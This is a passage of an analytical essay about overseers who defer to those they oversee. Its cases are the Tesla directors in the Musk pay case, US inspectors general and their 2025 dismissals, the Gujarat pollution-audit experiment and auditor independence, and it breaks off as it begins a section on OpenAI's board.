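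In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. She found that Musk had controlled the process even though he owned only about 22% of the shares. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the board's compensation committee, had known Musk for about 15 years. Another committee member, Antonio Gracias, had done business with him for longer and regularly went on holiday with his family. Todd Maron, the company lawyer who worked on the deal, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. McCormick noted that another director, Robyn Denholm, had earned most of her wealth from her pay as a Tesla director. The exchange rules do not count such pay against a director's independence.

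McCormick concluded that the directors had not really bargained with Musk, and that Tesla had misled shareholders by describing key directors as independent. The directors may still have believed in the deal. Tesla met the targets and its shareholders became much richer. But McCormick pointed out that Musk's existing shares already gave him a strong reason to increase the company's value, and the board had never tested whether he would accept less. If the directors had a duty to find out and held back because of their ties to him, they were deferring to him, even if the deal was worth its price.

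Tesla's shareholders voted for the package again in June 2024, but in December McCormick ruled that the new vote could not reinstate it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. It held that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy because that would leave Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it awarded Tesla one dollar in damages. The court did not overturn McCormick's findings about the directors' independence.

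By then Delaware had changed its law. Since March 2025, its courts have had to presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence test. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with substantial and specific evidence of a material interest or relationship. A lawsuit like Tornetta's would therefore now start from a definition of independence that does not mention friendship or count board fees.

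## Inspectors general in the US government

Inspectors general in the US government have almost the opposite problem from independent directors, who can dismiss a chief executive but often rely on that person for information. Each inspector general works inside a department or agency and has a legal right to see its records, but cannot order anyone there to change anything. The agency's head and the president are both principals. The president chooses the heads of the largest departments and can dismiss their inspectors general. Congress and the public are the beneficiaries.

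### What the 1978 Act provides

Before the Inspector General Act of 1978, auditors at many agencies worked for the managers whose programmes they audited. The Act created 12 inspectors general, and there are now 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Inspectors general must be chosen for their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigation, regardless of party affiliation.

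Inspectors general choose much of what they examine, hire their own staff and can subpoena documents. An agency head cannot suppress their results or block an audit or investigation, except that some can be blocked on national security grounds. Twice a year each inspector general summarises the office's work, and at most agencies the head must send the summary to Congress unaltered within 30 days, though they may add comments. The head must forward a report of an especially serious problem within seven days. Most inspectors general must also post their audit reports online within three days of submitting them to the agency.

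Their formal power stops there. *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* (Kempf and Cabrera, 2019) describes the job as producing information for people who have the power to act on it, so w in the decision rule depends on those people. A damning report may achieve a great deal if Congress holds hearings on it, but very little if the president's allies control Congress and ignore it.

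The president nominates 35 of the 70 inspectors general, mostly at large departments, and the Senate confirms them. Agency heads appoint the other 35, mostly at smaller agencies. The second method looks weaker because agency heads choose their own overseers, as many chief executives chose their directors before 2002. Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, argued that independence grows with the distance between the appointer and the agency being audited.

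The president can remove any of the 35 inspectors general who are presidential appointees without anyone's agreement, but some of those whom agencies appoint are harder to dismiss. If a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing to a removal. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause, and only if seven of the nine postal governors and three outside regulators agree.

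Since 2008, the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, and since 2022 the notice has had to include "detailed and case-specific reasons". The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places this rule between unlimited removal and removal only for cause. The notice gives Congress time to object and to protect unfinished investigations, but a president willing to accept the objections can still remove the inspector general. Inspectors general therefore have much weaker insulation than federal judges, and c in the decision rule is well above zero.

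For decades, custom protected inspectors general better than the law did. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 when he took office in 1981, but members of both parties complained, and he renominated five of them. After that, new presidents left inspectors general in place until 2025, though Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one. In 2020 Donald Trump removed several, including Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint over Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Another, Steve Linick, had been investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, according to *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, by the advocacy group American Oversight.

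### Testing independence by counting reports

Kempf and Cabrera asked whether the legal protections made any difference in practice. They counted the audits completed and investigations closed by 54 offices between April 2005 and September 2015, using each office's 21 half-yearly reports from that period. If the law had fully insulated the offices from politics, these counts should not have depended on who was president, which party controlled Congress or who ran the agency.

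Kempf and Cabrera found that inspector general offices led by presidential appointees produced more than those led by agency appointees. Output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president. The patterns differed between audits, which examine programmes, and investigations, which examine people suspected of misconduct. Kempf and Cabrera suggest that audits may be more political than investigations.

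The first result fits Kepplinger's argument about distance. But presidential appointees also work at the largest departments, which have more to audit and get more attention from Congress, so it is hard to attribute the result to the method of appointment alone. A change of president can also alter output for reasons unrelated to deference, because new programmes need new audits.

The study's main weakness is that it measured the offices' output. An inspector general could defer to an agency head on every important matter and still publish dozens of harmless audits, while one who took on a difficult case might publish fewer. Kempf and Cabrera say they found no evidence that presidents, agency heads or Congress directed the offices' work. Their results suggest that politics affected how much the offices did, but cannot show whether anyone held back a criticism.

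### Acting officials who want the permanent post

When an inspector general leaves, a deputy usually takes over as acting inspector general until there is a permanent replacement. An acting official who hopes to become that replacement needs the support of the president or the agency's leaders, and a critical report could keep them from getting the job. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a common objection to leaving posts vacant. But some inspectors general and staff who answered a GAO survey disagreed, saying that acting officials have the same legal powers as permanent ones and that most are career employees who value independence.

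The critics' standard example is Charles Edwards, who was acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security from 2011 to 2013 and wanted the permanent post. In April 2014 a bipartisan Senate subcommittee reported that he had socialised with senior department officials, relied on their advice and changed or delayed reports to suit them. It concluded that he had put his office's independence at risk. Edwards had denied wrongdoing.

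Agencies routinely comment on draft reports, so an inspector general who changes the wording after talking with officials is not necessarily deferring to them. The change is more suspicious when those officials can help the inspector general get a job. But Edwards may have been protecting friendships as well as his job prospects, or he may have been a bad choice for the position. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to a scheme to steal government software and data.

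Steven Stebbins, by contrast, found fault with the defense secretary. He had become the Pentagon's acting inspector general after Trump dismissed Robert Storch in January 2025. That March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to share details of American air strikes in Yemen shortly before they began. In December 2025 Stebbins's office reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending the information from his personal phone, and had put the mission and American pilots at risk.

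Hegseth declined an interview and gave a written statement instead. He later called the report a "total exoneration" and said he had shared no classified information. The investigators accepted that a defense secretary has the authority to declassify information, which supports part of his account, but that authority did not excuse his use of a personal phone and an unapproved app.

The Signal report shows that acting officials do not always defer. It is weaker evidence about those who want to stay on, because Trump had already nominated someone else for the permanent post. Keeping quiet would also have been harder for Stebbins than for most, because the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review and *The Atlantic* had published the messages. Criticising Hegseth still took some resolve, since the president had recently dismissed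 Stebbins's predecessor.

### Joseph Cuffari and the integrity committee

Unlike Edwards, Joseph Cuffari had a secure position. Trump appointed him inspector general at Homeland Security in 2019, and the Senate confirmed him for an indefinite term. In 2024 the integrity committee, a panel of mostly inspectors general that investigates complaints about their colleagues, issued findings against him.

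The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* reports that the panel found Cuffari had abused his authority, committed substantial misconduct and undermined his office's independence. Its findings included that he had misled the Senate before his confirmation and spent about $1.4 million on a law firm to investigate former employees. The panel left open the possibility of his removal.

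Cuffari rejected the findings. He had already sued the committee in 2023, arguing that its investigation was unlawful. *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, published by the conservative Daily Signal, repeats allegations that the committee singled him out after he criticised Biden's border policies. It also describes a GAO review that found the committee had missed deadlines, discarded complaints it should have investigated and failed to monitor conflicts of interest properly. These failings are a reason to be cautious about the committee's judgements, but they don't disprove its specific findings against Cuffari.

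Much of the misconduct the committee described was misuse of the office's freedom rather than deference, such as using public money to pursue former staff. The rules that make it hard for an agency to silence an inspector general also make it hard for anyone to discipline one.

Trump kept Cuffari in January 2025 while dismissing almost every other inspector general at a Cabinet department. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an advocacy group, argues that a president who wanted to remove poor performers would have started with him. But Cuffari was not a dependable ally. In March 2026 he told congressional committees that Homeland Security had "systematically obstructed" his office. Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases and was holding up a criminal investigation.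 A month earlier, the department's top lawyer had asked for a list of the office's current work and suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down.

Cuffari's letter is weak evidence of how he treats the department's other misconduct, because he was defending his own office's powers, much as Lisa Cook was defending her job at the Federal Reserve. The letter does show that a legal right to records is of little use when an agency refuses to hand them over.

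### The dismissals of January 2025

Late on Friday, January 24, 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, the White House sent inspectors general identical two-sentence emails dismissing them "due to changing priorities". Some counts give 17 dismissals and others 18, partly because the White House tried to remove the Treasury's inspector general when that post was vacant, according to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025). The email went to a deputy, Loren Sciurba, who had never been inspector general and stayed in his existing job.

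Trump had not given Congress notice or reasons. He told reporters that he did not know the inspectors general he had dismissed, but that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs. He also called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do", although no president had dismissed inspectors general in this way since Reagan.

Eight of them sued in February, with Storch as the lead plaintiff. Justice Department lawyers argued that the law lets a president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". Part of their argument, TribLive reported, was that the law authorises removal in one sentence and requires notice in another.

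On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had obviously violated the Act but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs. To win reinstatement, they had to show harm that a later judgment could not repair. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that they failed because, if they went back, Trump could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. They had therefore lost only 30 days of work, which Reyes did not consider irreparable. She also called it "a close call" whether Congress could limit the president's power to remove inspectors general at all.

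*The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) notes that the judge in *Storch v. Hegseth* put off deciding on back pay until the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling favoured the president. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the lawsuit as ongoing.

Her reasoning exposes a weakness in protections that only require notice. If a president fires an official without giving notice, a court may see little point in reinstating the official. The month after the ruling, according to Pasternak, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi, the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, also without proper notice or reasons.

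A rule requiring another body's consent is harder to get around than a notice rule, because an agency can give notice by sending a letter and waiting, but it cannot supply the other body's consent. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that in November 2026 upheld an order protecting the head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. By law, his removal needed the approval of a separate advisory board.

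Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, propose fixed terms and removal only for cause. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the *Slaughter* decision affects what Congress can do for inspectors general. Critics of stronger protection also point out that removal only for cause could keep a poor performer in office, and Cuffari's case shows how long complaints about an inspector general can go unresolved.

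### Who replaced them

Many inspector general posts stayed empty, and when Trump did fill one, he often chose someone who had worked for him or for the agency they would oversee. Pasternak cites a news count in which six of eight new inspectors general had held political or policy jobs in one of Trump's administrations. Christopher Fox had advised the director of national intelligence before he became the intelligence agencies' inspector general, and John Walk had advised the agriculture secretary. Trump appointed Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general.

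Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to its secretary, Doug Collins. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that Mason stopped publishing early warnings about urgent problems after Collins's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Employees also told NOTUS that she had delayed reports and limited discussion of staff shortages at the department's request. Drafts of one report contained sections on the loss of primary care doctors that were missing from the published version.

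Mason replied that the early warnings had been burdensome and had little effect, and that the deleted sections were outside the report's scope. She told NOTUS that she listens to Collins's concerns but makes the final decisions, and that her office remains independent. A White House spokesperson described Trump's nominees as highly qualified. Mason's fellow inspectors general have since elected her to chair their council, CIGIE, according to its *Newsroom* page.

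Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, argued more openly for a close relationship, telling staff in a recorded meeting that Congress had wanted inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". His view has some merit, since the Act asks inspectors general to help agencies improve, and an agency head may be franker with a friendly overseer, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of company boards. But shareholders can replace a board that is too friendly, and an inspector general with a legal right to records should depend less on the agency head's goodwill.

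If Mason and Harrison sincerely believe this is how the job should work, they are not deferring, and the problem is how they were chosen, as it may have been in Pakistan's courts. Protecting such appointees from dismissal could even stop a later president from replacing them.

### Fewer staff and fewer reports

By 2026 inspectors general's offices had shrunk and were publishing less. Most of the figures come from organisations that oppose the administration's actions, though they rely largely on official data. The most detailed are in *Oversight diminished* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit that campaigns for a more effective civil service and has criticised Trump's staffing policies. CREW, which campaigns on government ethics, counts the vacancies in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*.

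| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the average Cabinet department's office, December 2024 to May 2026 | Down 19% | Partnership for Public Service (nonprofit) |
| Staff at inspectors general's offices overall, 2024 to early 2026 | Down about 12% | Pasternak (advocacy group) |
| Audit reports from Cabinet departments' offices, October 2025 to March 2026, against the 2020–2024 average | Down 15% | Partnership for Public Service (nonprofit) |
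| Investigative reports, same offices and periods | Down 25% | Partnership for Public Service (nonprofit) |
| Presidentially appointed posts vacant at the end of 2025 | 55% | CREW (advocacy group) |

The two staffing figures differ partly because they cover different periods and offices. The Partnership's average also gives a small department the same weight as a large one.

A smaller staff notices fewer problems, even if its members are as willing to object as before. The Partnership for Public Service found that the three offices with the largest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. In the Education Department's inspector general office, staff fell by 28% and investigative reports by 54%. In the Housing and Urban Development office, they fell by 25% and 59%.

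Reports therefore fell much faster than staff. The number of investigative reports per employee dropped by roughly 36% at Education and 45% at Housing and Urban Development. The comparison is loose, because the staffing figures start in December 2024 and the reports are measured against a five-year average. Fear of investigating could explain the drop, but so could a shortage of staff, since the Partnership points out that investigations are mostly optional and a stretched office will drop them first. The six months it counted also included a 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025. As with Kempf and Cabrera's study, the totals do not show whether the remaining reports had become milder.

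### Whether dismissals deter those who remain

Inspectors general may be less afraid to object under a president who dismisses them whatever they do than under one who dismisses only critics, because objecting does not make their dismissal any more likely under the first president.

This example uses the overseer from the first section, with w = 0.5, v = 10, k = 4 and a loss of 3 if dismissed. The chances of dismissal below are invented.

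| Chance of dismissal if silent | Chance if the overseer objects | Extra career cost (c) | w × v | c + k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 1.95 | 5 | 5.95 | Stays silent |
| 60% | 70% | 0.3 | 5 | 4.3 | Objects |

In the second row, the overseer will probably lose the job anyway and has little reason to keep quiet.

The January dismissals looked more like the second row. Trump removed people he said he did not know, and the emails contained no accusations against them. American Oversight notes that several of their offices had looked into companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump, but a purge of this size would have included some such offices by chance.

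Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, kept his job when Trump dismissed other inspectors general in January 2025. On February 10, his office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened controls over $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed him the next day. The White House gave no reason, and the timing could in principle be a coincidence, but an employee later told Senate investigators that everyone "down to our entry level auditors" had noticed it.

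That testimony appears in a May 2025 report by Senate Democrats, which Cornett summarises. Other employees said colleagues were terrified to report anything unfavourable about their agency, and one concluded that the Act "doesn't protect us at all". Staff gave NOTUS similar accounts more than a year after the January dismissals. A senior official said career officials in acting posts were mostly "sitting on their hands". An Education Department employee said agents worried about drawing attention to themselves after a senior investigator lost her law enforcement role.

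These accounts agree with one another, and people inside the offices are well placed to know. But the speakers were anonymous, the Senate report was partisan, and employees who felt no pressure had less reason to talk. The accounts also can't show how many findings staff left out of reports because they were afraid. Comparing drafts with published reports would be a better test, but it would miss anything staff were too afraid to write down. The missing sections at Veterans Affairs, for example, show only what a new inspector general removed.

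Some officials objected despite the risk of losing their jobs. René Rocque became acting inspector general at the Education Department when Trump dismissed her superior in January 2025. On May 23 she told House committees that the department was delaying and refusing her requests for information about its staff cuts. Trump replaced her on June 4. In November he dismissed Joe Allen, who led the inspector general's office at the Federal Housing Finance Agency. According to media reports that Pasternak cites, Allen was about to tell Congress that his agency was not cooperating.

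The January dismissals did not silence everyone. Rocque, Allen, Stebbins and Cuffari all knew about them and still objected or were preparing to, which is why their cases became known. An official who thought about Rocque's letter and decided not to write a similar one would have left no record.

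## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

A private auditor who criticises a company can lose it as a client, much as an inspector general who criticises an agency can lose their job. US law requires publicly traded companies to have an outside firm check their accounts, and private auditors also check food safety, timber and factory pollution. They have a duty to be impartial, but the business they audit usually chooses and pays them, which makes its managers the principal. The beneficiaries are the people who rely on the audit, such as investors, lenders or families near a factory.

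*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) quotes a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court opinion that calls the auditor a "public watchdog" who must be totally independent of the client. But clients can fire their auditors, as *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) points out, and they are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. The fees an auditor would lose count toward c in the decision rule, so legal independence alone gives the auditor little insulation.

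Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to choose and pay their auditors makes audits worse. Outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found. Pollution audits are easier to study, because a second person can go back to the factory and measure again.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme's safeguards required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban firms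 that filed false reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a study of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new arrangement and left the others under the old one.

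| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks used to monitor auditors | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges carried out the repeat checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the first year, every auditor received the same fee regardless of accuracy. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The colleges also checked some plants under the old system, but nobody used those results to reward or punish auditors.

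Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat checks found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

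The invented readings are clearer evidence of deference than a board's approval of a chief executive's plan, because directors may honestly support the plan, while an auditor who took no sample could not have sincerely believed the reading. Some auditors may have invented numbers to save money. They also missed some very clean plants, which suggests that they often wrote down a standard figure instead of measuring. But readings above the limit would have been just as easy to invent, and the ones the auditors reported suited the client.

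The reform cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they audited a plant in the reformed system. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

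About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because they had cleaned up their waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the highest readings.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. Honest reports changed these plants' behaviour because the regulator was likely to act on them. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when they found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit.

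### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Each plant in the reformed system got all the reforms, so the experiment cannot measure what each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the reforms individually, and they expected some to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would keep winning business, even with a few repeat checks. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could pocket the extra money or share it with the plant.

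Higher fees alone probably don't explain the improvement. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee rose by only about 21,000. On average, an auditor would have made more money by continuing to invent numbers than by testing properly, at least until a repeat check exposed the fraud.

The timing of the changes gives some evidence that paying auditors a bonus for accuracy made their reports more honest. At plants in the reformed system, the pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus began. It did not jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time.

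The combination fits Tirole's model of the engineer who counts faulty pieces. Random assignment and a central fund gave Gujarat's auditors something like the engineer's fixed wage, and the repeat checks measured the quality of their audits independently, so careful work could be rewarded.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform produced a net benefit of about $6,000 per plant. But they followed it for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start to collude with auditors.

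### When auditors believe their clients

An auditor who writes down a pollution reading without taking a sample knows that the reading is invented. Company accounts leave more room for sincere mistakes, because accountants must often judge when to record income or what a rarely traded asset is worth. Moore and colleagues argue that most auditors who favour a client in such cases do not realise they are doing so.

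People who want to reach a particular conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to examine contrary evidence more critically. They are also more willing to accept someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors usually review figures the client has prepared.

Small concessions can then build on one another. In the first year, an auditor might accept a borderline accounting method. If the client goes a little further the next year, objecting would raise awkward questions about the earlier decision. By the third year, the auditor may approve a clear violation, hoping the client will soon correct it, and by the fourth, both may be hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

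In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can set a bias aside when they have a reason to. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and two agents, one advising each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors.

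On average, sellers' agents estimated the company's value at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents, for example, thought their role had raised their estimates by only about $0.9 million.

Some agents received a fixed $9 for their work, others earned more if their client got a good price, and others depended on the client for future business. The method of payment made no detectable difference to the bias in their private estimates, although a study with only 56 agents could have missed a modest effect. Even the agents on a fixed fee gave estimates that favoured their clients, though they had nothing to gain from doing so and could lose the $3 bonus if their estimates were biased.

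Professional auditors showed a smaller bias in another experiment in the same article. Moore and colleagues gave auditors at a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases, with no real client who could reward or dismiss them. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that an outside investor had.

An auditor may also hold back out of concern for the client. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* describes a test in which eighty experienced auditors considered a hypothetical company in trouble. They were reluctant to warn investors because they feared a warning would push the company into bankruptcy.

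Unconscious bias limits what insulation can achieve. Setting c to zero helps an overseer who is afraid to mention a problem, but not an auditor who sincerely believes the client's figures and so has not noticed one. Such an auditor is not acting against their own judgement, though they may be failing in their duty to judge impartially. Threats of prison or lawsuits may also do little, since they mainly deter people who know they are doing wrong.

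The laboratory evidence may exaggerate the difficulty. The agents began by taking a side, which auditors are not supposed to do, and some may have wanted their private estimates to match their public advice. Nobody faced punishment for fraud. In Gujarat, the same firms reported more honestly at some plants than at others in the same period, which is hard to attribute to bias they could not control. Incentives probably work better when an auditor can measure the answer than when it depends on judgement.

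### A last year with the client

If fear of losing a client makes auditors lenient, they should become stricter when they are about to lose the client anyway. Many countries require the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand it over after a set period. *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) explains that in the United States, both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must be replaced at least every five years, although the audit firm can stay.

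Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, tested the effect of compulsory partner rotation in China using records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require to a company's draft accounts. Most research relies on the final accounts alone, so it misses errors that were corrected at the auditor's insistence. They found that adjustments were more frequent in a partner's last year before rotation and in the new partner's first year.

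The rise in the last year resembles the last-term effect among state judges, who favoured their donors less when they could not run again. But a departing partner may also correct errors to avoid embarrassment when a successor goes through the accounts. In that case, the partner is responding to the coming review rather than to being free of the need to please the client. The partner's firm also usually hopes to keep the client, so the partner may still want to please colleagues by keeping the client happy.

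Audit partners can often return to a former client after a cooling-off period, so a partner who hopes to come back has a reason to leave on good terms. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that a return was more likely when the client had faced larger adjustments just before that period ended. The returning partners then treated their former clients more favourably, judging by how rarely they issued anything other than a clean audit opinion.

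American evidence for rotation is weaker. A study of US regulators' data from 2008 to 2014, summarised by CPA Practice Advisor, found that audit quality was mostly unrelated to how long a partner had worked with a client. However, companies announced more corrections to their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived. The new partners may have been finding errors that their predecessors missed, which would support rotation.

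### Analysts who join the companies they rate

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

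Individual analysts may also want jobs at the companies they rate. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. The researchers judged whether a rating was generous by comparing it with another agency's rating of the same company. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other companies they covered.

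Hope of a job probably led the analysts to inflate these ratings, although they may not have been aware of its influence. A general habit of leniency would have affected all their ratings. Sincere admiration for the companies they later joined is possible but less likely, because market-based measures of credit quality indicated that the inflated ratings had also become less informative.

The Chinese partners and the credit analysts were both near the end of their time as overseers, but they behaved in opposite ways because a partner in the last year of an audit needed less from the client than before, while an analyst about to join a company needed more from it. Protecting analysts from dismissal would not help, because what they risk losing is the job offer. That loss belongs in k, as it does for a retiring legislator who hopes to become a lobbyist.

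### Reputation and lawsuits

Defenders of the existing system say auditors already have good reasons to be honest. Investors value an audit only if they trust the firm behind it, and they can sue the firm if it approves false accounts. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, shut down after the Enron scandal.

Moore and colleagues reply that these penalties are distant and uncertain, while an angry client is an immediate problem. The firm's interests can also differ from those of the partner who handles the client. The following figures are invented.

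| | Certain loss from refusing to approve the accounts | Possible loss from approving them | Chance of that loss | Expected loss from approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | $3 million | $200 million | 2% | $4 million |
| Partner | $300,000 | $5 million | 2% | $100,000 |

The partner would benefit from approving what the firm would do better to refuse. A firm can reduce this problem by having other experts review the partner's decisions. Andersen had a group of experts for this, but the firm's most senior leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

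Reputation probably has some effect. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few large audit firms. But reputation did not prevent widespread false reporting under Gujarat's old system, and the American accounting scandals happened in a market dominated by five firms.

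### What rotation loses

A new auditor has to learn how the client's business works, and may miss problems that the previous one would have recognised. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found signs of difficulty in the first year after a new partner took over. At audit firms outside the four largest, the difficulties lasted at least three years. Changing the whole audit firm could be more disruptive, because the new partner would have fewer colleagues who knew the client. A 2003 US government study concluded that compulsory rotation of audit firms might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence.

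Research by Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang, reported in CPA Practice Advisor (2018), questioned whether changing only the audit partner was an adequate substitute for changing the firm. The European Union has gone further than the United States by requiring companies to invite bids from other auditors after ten years.

Moore and colleagues think that a long, comfortable relationship is as great a risk as an auditor's unfamiliarity with the client, though they accept that the evidence on compulsory rotation of audit firms is mixed. Gujarat's old system suggests that rotation can still leave auditors with a reason to be lenient. It limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but the plant could choose the replacement, so a lenient auditor could expect to find work at other plants.

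### Changing who chooses and who pays

Random assignment stops the client from choosing its auditor, and a central fund stops the client from rewarding a favourable report with a higher fee. Who pays is also a question for the outside evaluators of AI companies. In every existing market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party directly hired its auditor. They suggest that auditors of company accounts might need assignments of several years, because learning a client's books takes time. But a long assignment would also give the auditor and the client more time to become friends.

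Moore and colleagues propose that a client hire an audit firm for a fixed period of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss it. A different firm would then take over. Auditors could not sell the client other services or take jobs with it. They would also make independent assessments instead of approving the client's accounting, which might reduce the temptation to go along with a slanted proposal.

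One proposed remedy is to have the board's audit committee, rather than management, choose the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires this at listed US companies. The committee's members must be independent directors, but they may still be friends of the chief executive or have joined the board under the current one.

Another proposal, by Joshua Ronen, would have companies buy insurance against losses from inaccurate accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and would want an accurate report because it would have to pay for any errors. A company with doubtful accounts would face a higher premium, which would also warn investors. But the company would still choose its insurer, so an insurer competing for business might prefer an auditor who did not drive clients away, although the risk of paying claims would limit how lenient it could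 be.

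## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit company to attract investors and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. The board was therefore the overseer, chief executive Sam Altman was the principal, and the public was the beneficiary. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 owned no shares in the company, so unlike an auditor, who can lose a client's fees, they didn't have to worry about losing money by offending him.

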